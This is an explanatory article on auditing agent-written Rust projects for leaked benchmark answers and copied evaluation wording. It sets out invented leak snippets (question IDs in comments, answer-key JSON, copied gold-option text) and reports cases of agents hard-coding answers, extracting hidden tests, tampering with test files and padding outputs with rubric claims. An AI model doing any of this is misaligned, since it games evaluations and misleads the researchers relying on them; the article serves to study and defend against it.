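# Checking AI-generated software for leaked test answers and evaluation wording

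## How can a test's answers end up inside generated software?

Language models now write whole software projects, which researchers usually grade by running the code. Benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench set programming tasks and count a task as solved when the code passes automatic tests. In a newer kind of benchmark, a second model is given the finished project and answers questions about how the software works. The model that wrote the software gets a higher score when the second model answers more questions correctly.

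In this kind of benchmark, the model that writes the software controls every word the second model reads, including the comments and README. It could raise its score without making the software any clearer by putting test answers or phrases copied from the test into the project. An audit for leaked answers searches the finished project for such material.

The case for asking questions about code depends on who will read it next. Tests show how code behaves, but not whether a reader can find their way around it. This used to be a concern for human maintainers. Increasingly, the next reader is another agent (a model that uses tools to open files, run commands and edit code), which has to check or extend what an earlier agent wrote. GitHub Next, which built *Repo Mind*, a research prototype that answers questions about whole repositories, observes that agents have become capable at local edits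 but still struggle to form a reliable picture of a large codebase.

*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) separates three questions about agent-written software: whether it behaves correctly, whether a later agent can recover what its author intended, and whether a later agent can change it safely. Lin's benchmark measures how well intent can be recovered. It uses concrete questions because studies of programmers at work have found that people ask such questions when they have to change a program.

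### How Build-and-Find works

Each task starts from a specification, a document that lists what the software must do and how its parts should fit together. Lin calls it "hidden" because the finder never gets it, though the builder works from it.

The builder is the model or agent that writes the software. It gets a fresh directory, a time limit, and a prompt that the harness (the program that runs the benchmark) generates from the specification. The artifact is everything in the directory when the builder finishes, including source files, tests, README, comments, and configuration. The harness then checks whether the artifact compiles.

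The finder is the model that must understand the artifact. It gets a copy of the artifact without build outputs or version history, and the question bank, a fixed set of 15 four-option questions per task. The finder searches, opens files and writes its choices into an answer file. The harness shuffles the options for each run, and afterwards undoes the shuffle and compares each choice with the gold answer, the option the benchmark counts as correct. Lin traced every gold answer to a particular item in the specification.

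For example, one question about a small web framework asks how the framework composes its middleware, the code that each request passes through on the way to the function that answers it. According to the gold option, the middleware forms a list of objects with one common interface, "whose registration order drives outer-to-inner call order". The three wrong options describe other designs that a competent programmer might have chosen. A finder can identify the right option from the code alone, without a document that spells out the answer. In one artifact by GPT-5.4-mini, a function in the server file collects the middleware into a list in the configured order, and another function passes that list to code that calls each item in turn.

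Lin then looks at two quantities. One is accuracy, the share of questions that the finder gets right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q\in Q^+}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_q=y_q\}$$

Here $\hat{y}_q$ is the finder's choice, $y_q$ is the gold answer, and $Q^+$ contains only the questions about features that, by Lin's labels, the builder really implemented. (It would be unfair to blame a finder for missing something that isn't there.)

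The other quantity is inspection effort, the number of new bytes that the finder retrieves or requests. Lin counts effort only in runs where the finder got every question in $Q^+$ right, and compares builders only within the same finder and task. In each comparison, a builder's average effort is divided by the lowest average among the builders, and the geometric mean of these ratios is the builder's score, $R_b$. A builder whose artifacts always took the least effort to inspect would score 1. Among the builders at the high reasoning setting, scores run from 1.03 to 1.98, so finders had to take in roughly twice as much material for the worst as for the best. Leaked answers could make a builder look better on both quantities, because a finder that sees the answers in the README can answer correctly after reading almost nothing.

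The study has two tasks, both in Rust: the web framework and a small database. Six models (two Claude, two GPT, two MiMo), each at a high and a low reasoning setting, make 12 builder configurations. Each configuration built each task twice, for 48 builds in total. Each configuration also served as a finder and inspected every build three times, for 1,728 inspection runs and 25,920 answers. Seven builds failed the compile check, six only because the builder had put the project one directory too deep and one because it contained no Rust source, so the main analysis covers the other 41. The median artifact has about 4,200 lines of source code. Two tasks in one language are a narrow sample of software, but the builds contain a lot of text where a copied phrase could appear.

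### Three routes into the artifact

Direct leakage is test material that appears in recognisable form in the generated software. The crudest case would be an answer key, a list that pairs questions with their correct answers. Question identifiers, option letters and copied phrasing also count. Lin searched the 47 builds that contained source files for these and found none.

The definition excludes the content of the specification, which belongs in the artifact. A benchmark like Build-and-Find only works if the builder carries that content over, and Lin accepts documentation as evidence alongside code. So an artifact is not suspect merely because a finder can answer every question from it. The test itself should not be in the artifact, but it can get there in three ways.

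The simplest way is for someone to show the test questions to the agent building the software. There can be a good reason to do this, because the agent needs feedback from the tests to improve its code. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write statistical models whose printed description another language model could understand. The language model gets a printed equation such as y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01 and has to say, for example, what the equation predicts when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97). The coding agent changes its code, runs the tests, checks whether the score went up, and tries again, often for dozens of rounds.

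But an agent in this position can also raise its score by printing "5.97" in the description. Singh and colleagues told the agents not to write in the answers without building a model, yet some of the resulting models printed hard-coded answers anyway. The researchers found this out because they had withheld 157 of their 200 tests from the agents. For future work, they suggest putting the tests behind an interface that gives the agent feedback without ever revealing the questions or expected answers in plain text.

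A builder that isn't shown the questions may still find them in its working environment. Build-and-Find gives its builders a specification but no questions, so a builder there would have to get the actual test this way. The best examples come from other kinds of benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which an agent had to fix a bug in the Ansible automation software and its container held both the official fix and the hidden tests. The agent extracted the test file and ran it, confirmed that its own files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and submitted the official patch.

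Neither case required a second model to read the result, but a builder could exploit the same carelessness by opening the question file and then writing the README to match. Lin's builders worked in directories inside the repository that held the benchmark, with no operating-system-level sandbox, so the precaution against this was weaker than it could have been. Finders in the same setup did sometimes read files outside their own directories. The benchmark harness in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) uses a simple, stricter arrangement, copying the files that the agent may see into a temporary sandbox and leaving the evaluation-only files outside.

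An agent with internet access can reach any website that hosts the benchmark. *Glasseek* (2026) studied leakage in agents that answer questions by searching the web. One agent, Agents-A1, had a leakage rate of 11.2%. It scored 91.6% on the leaked questions, and 46.5% on the same questions with safeguards against leakage in place. These agents answer the questions themselves, so the figures don't carry over to a builder whose answers have to pass through an artifact and a finder. But they suggest that agents make good use of answers they come across.

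Finally, a builder can work out from its instructions what will score well on the test. This is hopeless on most benchmarks. In CAISI's comparison, all 14 models tried on at least one hacking challenge to guess the secret solution string from clues in the prompt, and none succeeded. But in Build-and-Find, the gold answers come from the specification that the builder is given. The specification for the middleware question contains the clause "the concrete registration order is preserved and drives the outer-to-inner call order". A builder that pastes this clause into the README reproduces the most distinctive part of the gold option without ever seeing the question, and quite possibly without trying to game the test.

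This makes inference the hardest route to judge, since the same sentence can be either documentation or evaluation wording, and a reviewer has to read the code to tell which. If the code calls middleware in registration order, a README that says so is accurate and useful to a human maintainer. If the code does something else, or if the README consists of such sentences and never explains where anything is, the builder has supplied evaluation wording, which is phrases from the questions, options or grading criteria used in place of a description of the software.

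A sandbox can't block this route either, because the builder needs its specification. A benchmark designer could word the options differently from the specification, which would help against copied phrases. Rewording wouldn't stop a builder from guessing the likely questions and truthfully answering each one in its README, but it isn't obvious that this is a problem.

### Three different problems

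People use "leakage" and "contamination" for several other failures, and an audit of the artifact does not deal with them.

The most familiar route is through a model's training data, which may contain benchmark items. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination, four of which reach the model through training and one during the run. A finder that had memorised the question bank in training could answer from memory, and the artifact would still look clean.

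Sometimes the evaluator leaves the answer in the task material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of one agent and model pair in which 32.67% of the apparent successes on SWE-bench involved a solution leaked this way. The model was allowed to read that material, so the fault lies with the task. The percentage can't be used to estimate how often other agents benefit from such leaks.

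Tampering with the scoring code is a separate problem from leaking answers. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by whether an intervention changes the information the system has about the answer or what the scorer does with an answer that is already fixed. Agents in CAISI's logs tampered with the test files of SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. An answer key in a README doesn't change the scorer, which correctly records that the finder chose the gold answer, but the finder got that answer from the README.

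## What are the signs of a leak, and what could each one gain?

Lin's checklist of direct leakage has seven signs. They differ in how much they would help a finder and how much they would prove about the builder, and a sign can be strong on one and weak on the other. For example, a stray question identifier reveals nothing about the answer, but it is hard to explain unless the builder saw the question file. The snippets below are all invented, and most concern the question about how the web framework composes its middleware.

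### Identifiers, letters and keys

In Lin's question bank the middleware question has the identifier `q_nw_04`. A builder that knew this could put it in a comment above the relevant function:

```rust
// q_nw_04
fn build_middlewares(config: &Config) -> Vec<Arc<dyn Middleware>> {
```

If a code comment contains a question's identifier, a finder that searches the project for that identifier goes straight to the right function. The comment only saves it some searching, because it still has to read the code and choose an option. The harness could remove even that benefit by giving the questions new random identifiers in every run. The comment is still about as strong as evidence of a leak can be, because builders get the specification but not the questions, so a question identifier could hardly get into the artifact without a leak.

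An option label is the letter of a choice. It might turn up in a README as "Middleware composition: B", or an answer key might list the letters for the whole test:

```json
{"q_nw_04": "B", "q_nw_05": "D", "q_nw_06": "A"}
```

Each run shuffles the options, so a key like this is no better than guessing. Without shuffling, it would give a finder full marks and take up only a few hundred bytes. The gold option of the middleware question is B in the question file, but the finder may see it as A, B, C or D, so a leaked letter is right one time in four. A finder that trusted the whole key would get 3.75 of 15 questions right on average, far fewer than by reading the code, so the leak would hurt the builder.

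The shuffle does have a weak point. It depends only on a seed number and on the question, so anyone with the harness and the seed can work out the shuffled letters in advance. A builder with that much access would have no reason to bother, because it could copy the text of the correct options instead:

```json
{"q_nw_04": "trait objects, called in registration order"}
```

This key survives any amount of shuffling. The finder compares the words with the four options and picks the one that fits. (A trait in Rust is an interface that several types can share, and a trait object is a value that the program handles only through that interface.)

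Hints about how the answers are distributed can go either way:

```markdown
Reviewer note: B is right more often than the other letters.
When unsure, take the longest option.
```

Shuffling the options makes the first sentence useless, but the advice about length still works because the longest option stays the longest in any position. In the middleware question, the gold option happens to be the longest by one word. This isn't evidence about the other 29 questions, but it shows how easily such a pattern could arise. A test author can weaken the hint by writing options of equal length.

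A builder could also leave a hint that the most conventional design is usually correct. This would add little in the current benchmark, because a capable finder already assumes it. Lin wants future tasks to vary the gold answer among equally plausible designs, so that the most common one is not systematically right. That would make the hint useless and make it harder for a finder to do well by guessing.

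### Copied text and requirement numbers

Copied phrasing is the most useful thing that a builder could leak into a multiple-choice test. Suppose the README contains this line:

```markdown
A list of trait objects whose registration order drives outer-to-inner call order.
```

The wrong options describe closures run one after another, a macro that generates different code for each route, and the types of an existing library called tower. None contains anything like "outer-to-inner call order", so a finder can match the line to the correct option without knowing what middleware is. Rewording the options for each run would defeat a finder that matched strings, but it would be much less effective against a language model, which can recognise the same idea in other words.

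How much a finder could gain from the copied line depends on the form of the question. Lin gave two finders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the middleware question without answer choices, three times each with the software and three times each without it. They described the design correctly all six times with the software and failed all six times without it. When the choices were visible, both models picked the right one every time, with or without the software. Leaking the option text therefore could not have raised their accuracy on the multiple-choice version, but on the open version it could have corrected all six wrong answers, at least if the grader didn't ask for supporting code.

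Requirement identifiers come from the specification. The gold answer to the middleware question traces to a structural requirement numbered SR4, and a builder might write:

```rust
// SR4: object-safe Middleware trait
pub trait Middleware: Send + Sync {
```

Tags such as "SR4" could again reduce how much the finder has to read, even though it has no specification in which to look them up. All the gold answers derive from the specification, so if the builder tags everything that a requirement covers, the finder can search for the tags and skip the rest of the project.

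Requirement numbers in the artifact are easier to explain innocently than question identifiers. Engineers in some industries label code with the requirement it fulfils so that a reviewer can check that nothing is missing, and a builder given numbered requirements may do the same out of habit. Lin still counts these numbers as a warning sign. The simplest remedy is to leave them out of the builder's instructions, so that any that appear in the artifact would need explaining.

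The last entry on the checklist is documentation that repeats evaluation wording in place of describing the implementation. An extreme case would be:

```markdown
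## Design
Middleware composition, routing and error handling all follow
the intended design. Every structural requirement is satisfied.
```

Someone who wants to change the software learns nothing from this text. It also doesn't help a finder in Build-and-Find, which has to choose between four specific designs, because it doesn't point to any of them. Text of this kind could only raise a score if a model were grading quality, as models now do in many benchmarks and training set-ups.

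### When a leak pays without raising accuracy

Finders that never saw any software answered 97.2% of Lin's questions correctly, so even a perfect leak could raise accuracy by less than three percentage points. A leak could improve the inspection-effort score, $R_b$, by far more.

The score is the geometric mean of a builder's effort ratios, one for each cell (Lin's term for a combination of one finder and one task):

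$$R_b=\left(\prod_{(f,t)\in C_b}\frac{c(b,f,t)}{\min_{b'}c(b',f,t)}\right)^{1/|C_b|}$$

Here $c(b,f,t)$ is the average number of bytes over the all-correct runs for builder $b$, finder $f$ and task $t$, and $C_b$ is the set of cells in which the builder has at least one such run.

Suppose there are three builders and a single cell. Builder A finds a way to leak the answers, while B and C leave their software as it was:

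| Builder | Bytes before the leak | Score | Bytes after the leak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (leaks) | 60,000 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| B (honest) | 40,000 | 1.0 | 40,000 | 4.0 |
| C (honest) | 80,000 | 2.0 | 80,000 | 8.0 |

Accuracy is unchanged, because the score only uses runs in which the finder got everything right. But A has moved from second place to first, and B, which wrote the most legible software of the three, now appears to need four times as much reading as the best. B and C keep the same ratio to each other, so the leak doesn't change how honest builders rank against each other, but it makes all of them look bad next to A. Lin's worst builder at the high reasoning setting scored 1.98, so a 4.0 would look like a serious defect.

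A's leak can put it ahead of B without working on every finder. Lin scores the high and low reasoning settings separately, each with six finders and two tasks, which makes 12 cells. Suppose A's leak works in only three cells and the other nine keep their original numbers. A's score is then $1.5^{9/12}\approx 1.36$, which is lower, and therefore better, than B's $4^{3/12}\approx 1.41$.

A drop to 10,000 bytes would leave plenty of room for the leaked text. The gold option of the middleware question is about 150 characters long, so fifteen like it come to a little over 2,000 bytes. It would be harder to get the finder to stop reading once it has them. Lin checked a sample of 72 correct answers and judged that the cited evidence at least partly supported 68 of them. Of those 68, 66 cited source files and only seven cited README or other documentation. A finder with that habit would read the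 leaked README and then go to the code anyway. It would save the bytes it would have used for searching, but the functions it opened would still add to the total.

A leak could also improve a third quantity, implementation coverage, which is the share of specified features that a builder actually built. Lin's labels for this depend partly on the finders' answers. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each chose the gold option in at least two of three runs, a script provisionally marked the feature as implemented. This rule determined 681 of the 720 labels. A builder could therefore get credit for a missing feature if its README described the feature convincingly enough that both models chose the gold option. The finders' accuracy wouldn't reveal the error, because those choices would count as correct.

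### Do models believe what comments claim?

The value of a leak depends on how readily a model accepts a description of code without checking it. The best evidence comes from model judges, which decide whether a program is correct. The finder has a different job, but both have to compare the comments with what the code does.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect human solution and removed all comments. They then asked several models whether each program solved its problem, first without comments and then with one added.

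Adding the comment "correct code" at the top of a program changed many verdicts. On Python, GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct programs without the comment and 92.2% with it, but its acceptance of incorrect programs also rose, from 36.9% to 49.0%. The effect on Llama-3.1-70B was larger, with acceptance rising from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for incorrect ones. The comment mostly made the models accept more programs rather than helping them tell correct code from incorrect code.

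Another test by Moon and colleagues is more relevant to a finder. They inserted two or three comments that misdescribed what the program did, and the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted as a judge fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. The working code was unchanged, and the judge could have seen from it that the comments were wrong. A false README might similarly mislead a finder about which design the software uses.

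Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of misdescriptions more than that of the "correct code" comment. In this experiment, on Python with Gemini 2.0 Flash, misdescriptions lowered acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points, down from 10.8. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, almost as much as before, and of incorrect ones by 6.7 points, down from 11.7. The extra step also reduced average accuracy on programs without added comments from 71.6% to 66.75%.

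The finders in Build-and-Find are much newer than these judges, which date from 2024, but it isn't clear how much that helps. *CodeCrash* (2025), which asked models to predict the output of programs containing misleading text, found that larger and newer models resisted it substantially better. Moon and colleagues found no such benefit from size, and on misdescribed tasks GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model has to trace the code to predict its output but can judge correctness without doing so. *CodeCrash* also found that models relied more on plausible hint comments when the problem was too hard for them. If finders behave the same way, a leaked hint would have the most effect on the questions that are hardest to answer without it.

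More recently, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested judges that chose between a good and a bad piece of code. It changed only the instructions around the code, for example by adding an appeal to authority or a distracting remark. Several cues made the judges more likely to pick the candidate the cue favoured, so accuracy rose when that candidate was correct and fell, often steeply, when it wasn't. A distraction cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. A README is a file that the finder chooses to open, and a model may give it less weight than its instructions. Still, a leaked gold answer would always point to the correct answer, so trusting it would raise the score.

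None of these experiments involved a writer aiming for a high score from the judge, but training can produce one. When a model's reward comes from a judge that applies a rubric (a list of marking criteria), the model may learn to write whatever that judge scores highly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built biases into the reward. In one condition, a small model received a bonus for praising its own answers. On an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit this bonus after about 480 training steps, compared with about 120 for a bonus for particular words. On a benchmark of health questions, the model with the self-praise bonus finished with a score of 36.1, against 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus. These figures can't show how often ordinary judges favour self-praise,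 because the researchers added that bias themselves.

Some cases arose without anyone planting anything. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers added criteria against the trick. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers in *OPD Before RL*, for which they trained models to answer science questions. One model learned first from example answers that a teacher had written with the rubric in view, and then from further training with rubric scores as its reward. It came to fill its answers with claims that they met the criteria. In one answer, it wrote that it had presented a derivation in full and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave that answer 1.000, compared with 0.648 for another model's answer that wrote out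 the central formula.

A search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. The researchers had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, and the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Under the same procedure, the score of a model trained by their preferred method went from 0.894 to 0.889. For their final comparison, they had a different judge quote the passage that satisfied each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

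These answers are prose, so the effect may not be the same size in software, but the way it arose is still relevant to Build-and-Find. The model never saw the rubric while answering. It picked up the wording from examples that someone else had written to satisfy the rubric, and further training rewarded the habit. A builder that works from a specification is in a somewhat similar position, since it too could learn to echo the source of the test without planning to cheat.

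Varying the criteria may be part of the remedy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them being included. It worked best when 30–50% of the criteria were removed, and raised scores from a separate, more trusted judge by up to 7% on a benchmark of research questions. A software benchmark could similarly draw its questions from a large pool, so a builder would gain less from filling the README with phrases aimed at fifteen particular questions.

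### Honest documentation and restated criteria

Overlap in wording can't show whether a builder has described its software or restated the test, because the specification and the gold option share phrases such as "outer-to-inner call order". The phrase's usefulness to a reader is a better guide than its source.

Two criteria seem reasonable. The sentence should be true of the code, and it should help with questions other than the one in the test. For the middleware, another question might be whether a logger registered ahead of the login check will record rejected requests. The criteria give these results on four invented cases:

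| README sentence | What the code does | True? | Helps with the logger question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each request passes through the middleware in the order of the configuration file." | Calls middleware in that order | Yes | Yes |
| "Registration order drives outer-to-inner call order." | Calls middleware in registration order | Yes | Yes |
| "Registration order drives outer-to-inner call order." | Sorts middleware by name first | No | No, it misleads |
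| "The middleware stack follows the intended design." | Calls middleware in registration order | Too vague to check | No |

The copied sentence passes when it accurately describes the code. This seems right, because there is no point in making a builder find a synonym for "outer-to-inner". The first sentence gives away the answer just as completely without sharing a distinctive phrase with the gold option, so an audit that penalized copied wording alone would mostly teach builders to paraphrase.

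Checking whether documentation is true can be a lot of work, but it catches things that a text search would never find. One of Lin's routing questions has a gold option that includes a limit on how much memory the framework may allocate per request. Lin checked the source code and found that at most one of the 20 web frameworks in the main analysis met the whole description. A README that repeated the limit from the specification would be false in almost every case, and a finder that relied on it would get the mark by choosing the gold option. A false sentence is a documentation failure whatever the motive, but the builder might have believed it, so showing that anyone was gaming the test takes other evidence.

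The criterion of helping with other questions works better on the whole README than on a single sentence, because plenty of good documentation answers exactly one question, such as which port the server uses by default. A reviewer could write new questions based on ordinary maintenance jobs, such as where to add a limit on request size, and compare how well finders do with and without the README. If the README helps only with the fifteen questions in the bank, the builder wrote it for the test.

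Long documentation is a poor warning sign, because honest builders differ a good deal in how much they explain. In Lin's sample, the Claude models often wrote long README sections about architecture and detailed comments at the top of source files. The GPT models wrote shorter READMEs and relied more on the organisation of the code. A rule that counted matching phrases would tend to flag Claude's software more often because it contains more prose. Long documentation also doesn't seem to have given those builders a better effort score. At the high reasoning setting, the two GPT models scored 1.03 and 1.32, while Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.51 and 1.58. With so few builders, these scores can't show that prose makes software slower to inspect, but they don't support the suspicion that the long READMEs contained the answers.

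A reviewer checking whether the builder saw the questions can learn more from the wrong options than from the gold one, because the gold option comes from the specification the builder was given, while the test writer came up with the wrong ones. For example, a README might say that the middleware is not a fold over closures, not a macro expanded for each route, and not built on the tower library. Even though each statement is true and could be useful, a builder working only from its instructions would be unlikely to reject exactly the three wrong options in the question unless the specification ruled out those designs. A mention of tower alone would not suggest a leak, since many Rust web projects use it.

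## What did the inspection of 47 generated repositories find, and how much does it show?

Lin manually inspected all 47 builds that contained source files and found none of the seven signs of direct leakage. The inspection covered source files, tests, READMEs, configuration and Cargo metadata, which describes a project and its dependencies for Cargo, Rust's build tool. It included the six builds whose only fault was that the project sat one directory too deep, which is reasonable because a misplaced directory has no bearing on whether the builder copied test answers.

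### What the paper leaves out

The paper describes this inspection only briefly and doesn't report how many people did it. Lin is the sole author and did the grading in another part of the study, so there may well have been only one.

It also doesn't give the time spent, which matters because there was so much code. Many of the artifacts have between 2,000 and 9,000 lines of source code. If the average is close to the median of about 4,200, the 47 builds total roughly 200,000 lines, which would take about 55 hours to read at one second per line. A text search would quickly find a question identifier, but to notice a comment that paraphrases an answer option, someone has to read the code with that task's 60 options in mind.

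There is some evidence that the inspection involved more than a search for strings, because it also produced remarks on how the builders organise their work, for example that the MiMo models often surrounded the program with more scaffolding and were less consistent between trials. But someone could notice this without reading every comment.

The paper doesn't report whether a second reader agreed with the first, or how close a sentence had to be to a question to count as copied. Honest documentation can share phrases with the gold options, so two careful readers could disagree about what was copied. Such judgements can vary, as another part of the study shows. Lin graded 96 free-text answers against a fixed rubric, and a language model that graded the same answers agreed on 82 of them. Lin was stricter in 12 of the 14 disagreements.

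The inspection's most important omission is a test of whether the reader would have noticed a leak. Errors found later in a different part of the study are a reason to want one. Lin's scoring depends on 592 labels that record which features the builders implemented. After submitting the paper, Lin checked some labels against the source code and found nine errors. A model-assisted check of all 592 then flagged 205, and Lin changed 195 of those, about a third of all the labels. Some of the changes were due to badly worded questions, but many were not.

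This doesn't show that the leak inspection was equally unreliable, because finders rather than a human reader produced most of the original labels. But it does affect the search for evaluation wording, because a reader who wrongly believed a feature existed would mistake a README sentence copied from the specification for honest documentation. The READMEs and comments for the 195 changed labels are worth rechecking for claims of features that the code lacks.

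### What the result says about these builds

The inspection found no direct leakage in the 47 builds. It covered every build with source files, so there is no sampling error, but the reader could have missed leakage that was there.

How likely a miss is depends on the number of leaks. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that the reader notices the leak in an artifact that has one. If $k$ of the artifacts have leaks and the reader's misses are independent, the chance of missing them all is

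$$(1-d)^k$$

A reader who catches each leak with 50% probability would miss a single leak half the time, but would miss all of five leaks in separate artifacts only about 3% of the time. So a clean result from even a mediocre reader is decent evidence against widespread leakage, but weak evidence against one or two isolated cases. The 3% figure is too low if the leaks are all of a kind the reader doesn't recognise, because a reader who misses one will then probably miss the rest.

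For two of the builds, a database and a web framework both made by MiMo 2.5, there is also some evidence that doesn't depend on the reader. Lin asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 eight questions about them, including the middleware question, without answer choices. The models answered correctly 38 times out of 48 with the software and 13 times out of 48 without it. The ten wrong answers given with the software fell on four questions. If the README had stated the gold answers to those four in plain words, the models would probably have got them right.

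This evidence is weaker than it looks. The finders had to cite source files, which may have made them distrust the README. According to the later label check, three of the four questions concern features that these two builds lack or don't clearly have, so a finder might have read a leaked answer and rejected it as false. The evidence also doesn't apply to the other 45 builds.

### What it says about future builds

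A benchmark designer also wants to know how often leaks would turn up if the same builders produced more software under the same conditions. For that question, the 47 builds are a sample, and finding no leaks in them does not show that the leak rate is zero.

Suppose each new build has a probability $p$ of containing a leak, and for now suppose that the reader never misses one. The chance that $n$ independent builds are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

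$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n=47$ this gives 6.2%. Dividing 3 by $n$ is a good approximation for samples of this size, and gives 6.4%. If the true rate were higher than 6.2%, 47 clean builds in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

The 6% figure is an upper bound on the share of builds with leaks, not an estimate of it. The true rate could easily be zero. It could also be 1%, in which case 47 builds would all be clean about 62% of the time. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 clean builds. The 48 builds in the study used about 358 million tokens (the units in which models process text), so 299 would use around 2.2 billion. Reading the code might be the bigger obstacle, because at 4,200 lines per build it would come to over 1.2 million lines.

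The 6.2% figure also assumes that the builds are independent, which is doubtful. Each of the 12 builder configurations produced four of the 48 builds. If some model has a habit of copying requirement numbers into comments, it will probably do so every time, and four clean builds from it are hardly more informative than one. In the extreme case, the study has only 12 independent observations, and the bound applies to the share of configurations that leak. Other groupings are possible too:

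| What counts as one independent observation | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A build | 47 | 6.2% |
| A configuration working on one task | 24 | 11.7% |
| A configuration | 12 | 22% |
| A model, at either reasoning setting | 6 | 39% |

Which row to use depends on how leaks arise. If a builder leaks because it comes across the question file while looking for something else, it might leak in one build and not the next, so counting builds would be reasonable. If it leaks because of how the model was trained, counting configurations or models would be better. The data can't show which explanation is correct, because there would have to be some leaks to see whether they cluster.

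No row covers a real change in conditions. All the builds are for two tasks in Rust, and treating each task as one independent observation would give a bound of 78%, which is nearly useless. The bounds don't apply to a new model, a prompt that rewards high finder scores, or a builder that knows about the inspection, which Lin treats as a separate test.

### Allowing for missed leaks

The bounds in the table assume a perfect reader. With a detection rate of $d$, the chance that a build both contains a leak and gets flagged is $pd$, so the calculation limits $pd$ rather than $p$. Dividing by $d$ gives the limit on leaks:

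$$p\le\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

At a detection rate of 50%, the bound for 47 independent builds doubles to a little over 12%. At a detection rate of 25%, the bound is about 25%. At zero there is no bound, because a reader who can't recognise leaks will report a clean result whatever the software contains.

The correction can be much smaller when the configurations are the independent units. If a configuration leaks in every build, the reader usually gets four chances to notice. With a 50% chance each time, the reader would catch at least one leak about 94% of the time, and the 22% bound would rise only to about 24%. But this holds only if the reader misses leaks through luck or fatigue. If the reader doesn't recognise that configuration's kind of leak, four chances are no better than one, and the bound would be 44%.

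So a lot depends on a number that nobody has measured for this inspection. There are two fairly cheap ways to measure it.

### Planting known leaks

One way is for someone other than the reader to put leaks into copies of some artifacts and mix these with untouched ones. The reader inspects the whole pile without knowing which copies contain leaks. If the reader finds 17 of 20 planted leaks, the estimated detection rate is

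$$\hat d=\frac{17}{20}=85\%$$

and the bound for 47 independent builds rises from 6.2% to 7.3%.

This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 leaks. A standard 95% interval for a detection rate of 17 out of 20 is about 64% to 95%. At the low end, the bound on leaks would be nearly 10%. Even a rough estimate of the detection rate is much more useful than no estimate.

A harder problem is to plant leaks that resemble the real ones. Suppose the 20 leaks were of four kinds, with these invented results:

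| Kind of planted leak | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Question identifier in a comment | 5 | 5 |
| Answer key in a configuration file | 5 | 5 |
| Sentence copied from a gold option | 5 | 5 |
| Paraphrase of a gold option in the README | 5 | 2 |

The overall rate is still 85%, but the reader found only 40% of the paraphrases. If real builders mostly paraphrase, the bound should be calculated with 40%, which makes it about 15%. If the tester had planted only identifiers, the reader would have scored 100%, and the test would not have shown how well the reader finds paraphrases. An auditor should report the rate for each kind of leak, although the rates will be very rough with only five planted leaks of each kind.

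Readers may also try harder when they know they are being tested. One way to reduce this effect is to plant the leaks in the real inspection and tell readers only that there may be some. Whoever plants them then has to keep a list and remove them all before anyone publishes the artifacts.

### Comparing two readers

The other way is to have two people inspect the same artifacts independently and then compare their lists, which requires no planted leaks. If the first finds 8 leaks, the second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, they have found 10 different leaks between them.

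The overlap gives an idea of how many they both missed. The second reader found 4 of the 8 leaks on the first reader's list, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the second reader's 6 leaks are half of all the leaks, there must be 12 in total. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ leaks found and $m$ in common, the estimate is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{8\times 6}{4}=12$$

About two leaks remain unfound, which brings the estimated total to 12. The first reader found 8 of the 12 (67%), and the two readers together found 10 (83%).

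Biologists devised this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are already marked. Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They use it to estimate how many defects remain in a document or program after several people have read it. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) describes the purpose as deciding whether an artifact needs another inspection.

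The formula assumes that the readers work independently and that all leaks are equally easy to find. The second assumption will usually be false, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 leaks, and 8 of them are paraphrases so subtle that neither reader recognises them. Among the other 12, the readers find 8 and 6, with 4 in common. The formula again gives 12, because the 8 subtle leaks don't affect any of these counts. The readers would think they had 2 leaks left to find when there were 10.

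Shared methods cause the same error. If both readers search for the same strings, they will find the same leaks and conclude that there are no others. The estimate can also be too high if one reader concentrates on the documentation and the other on the code, because their lists will hardly overlap.

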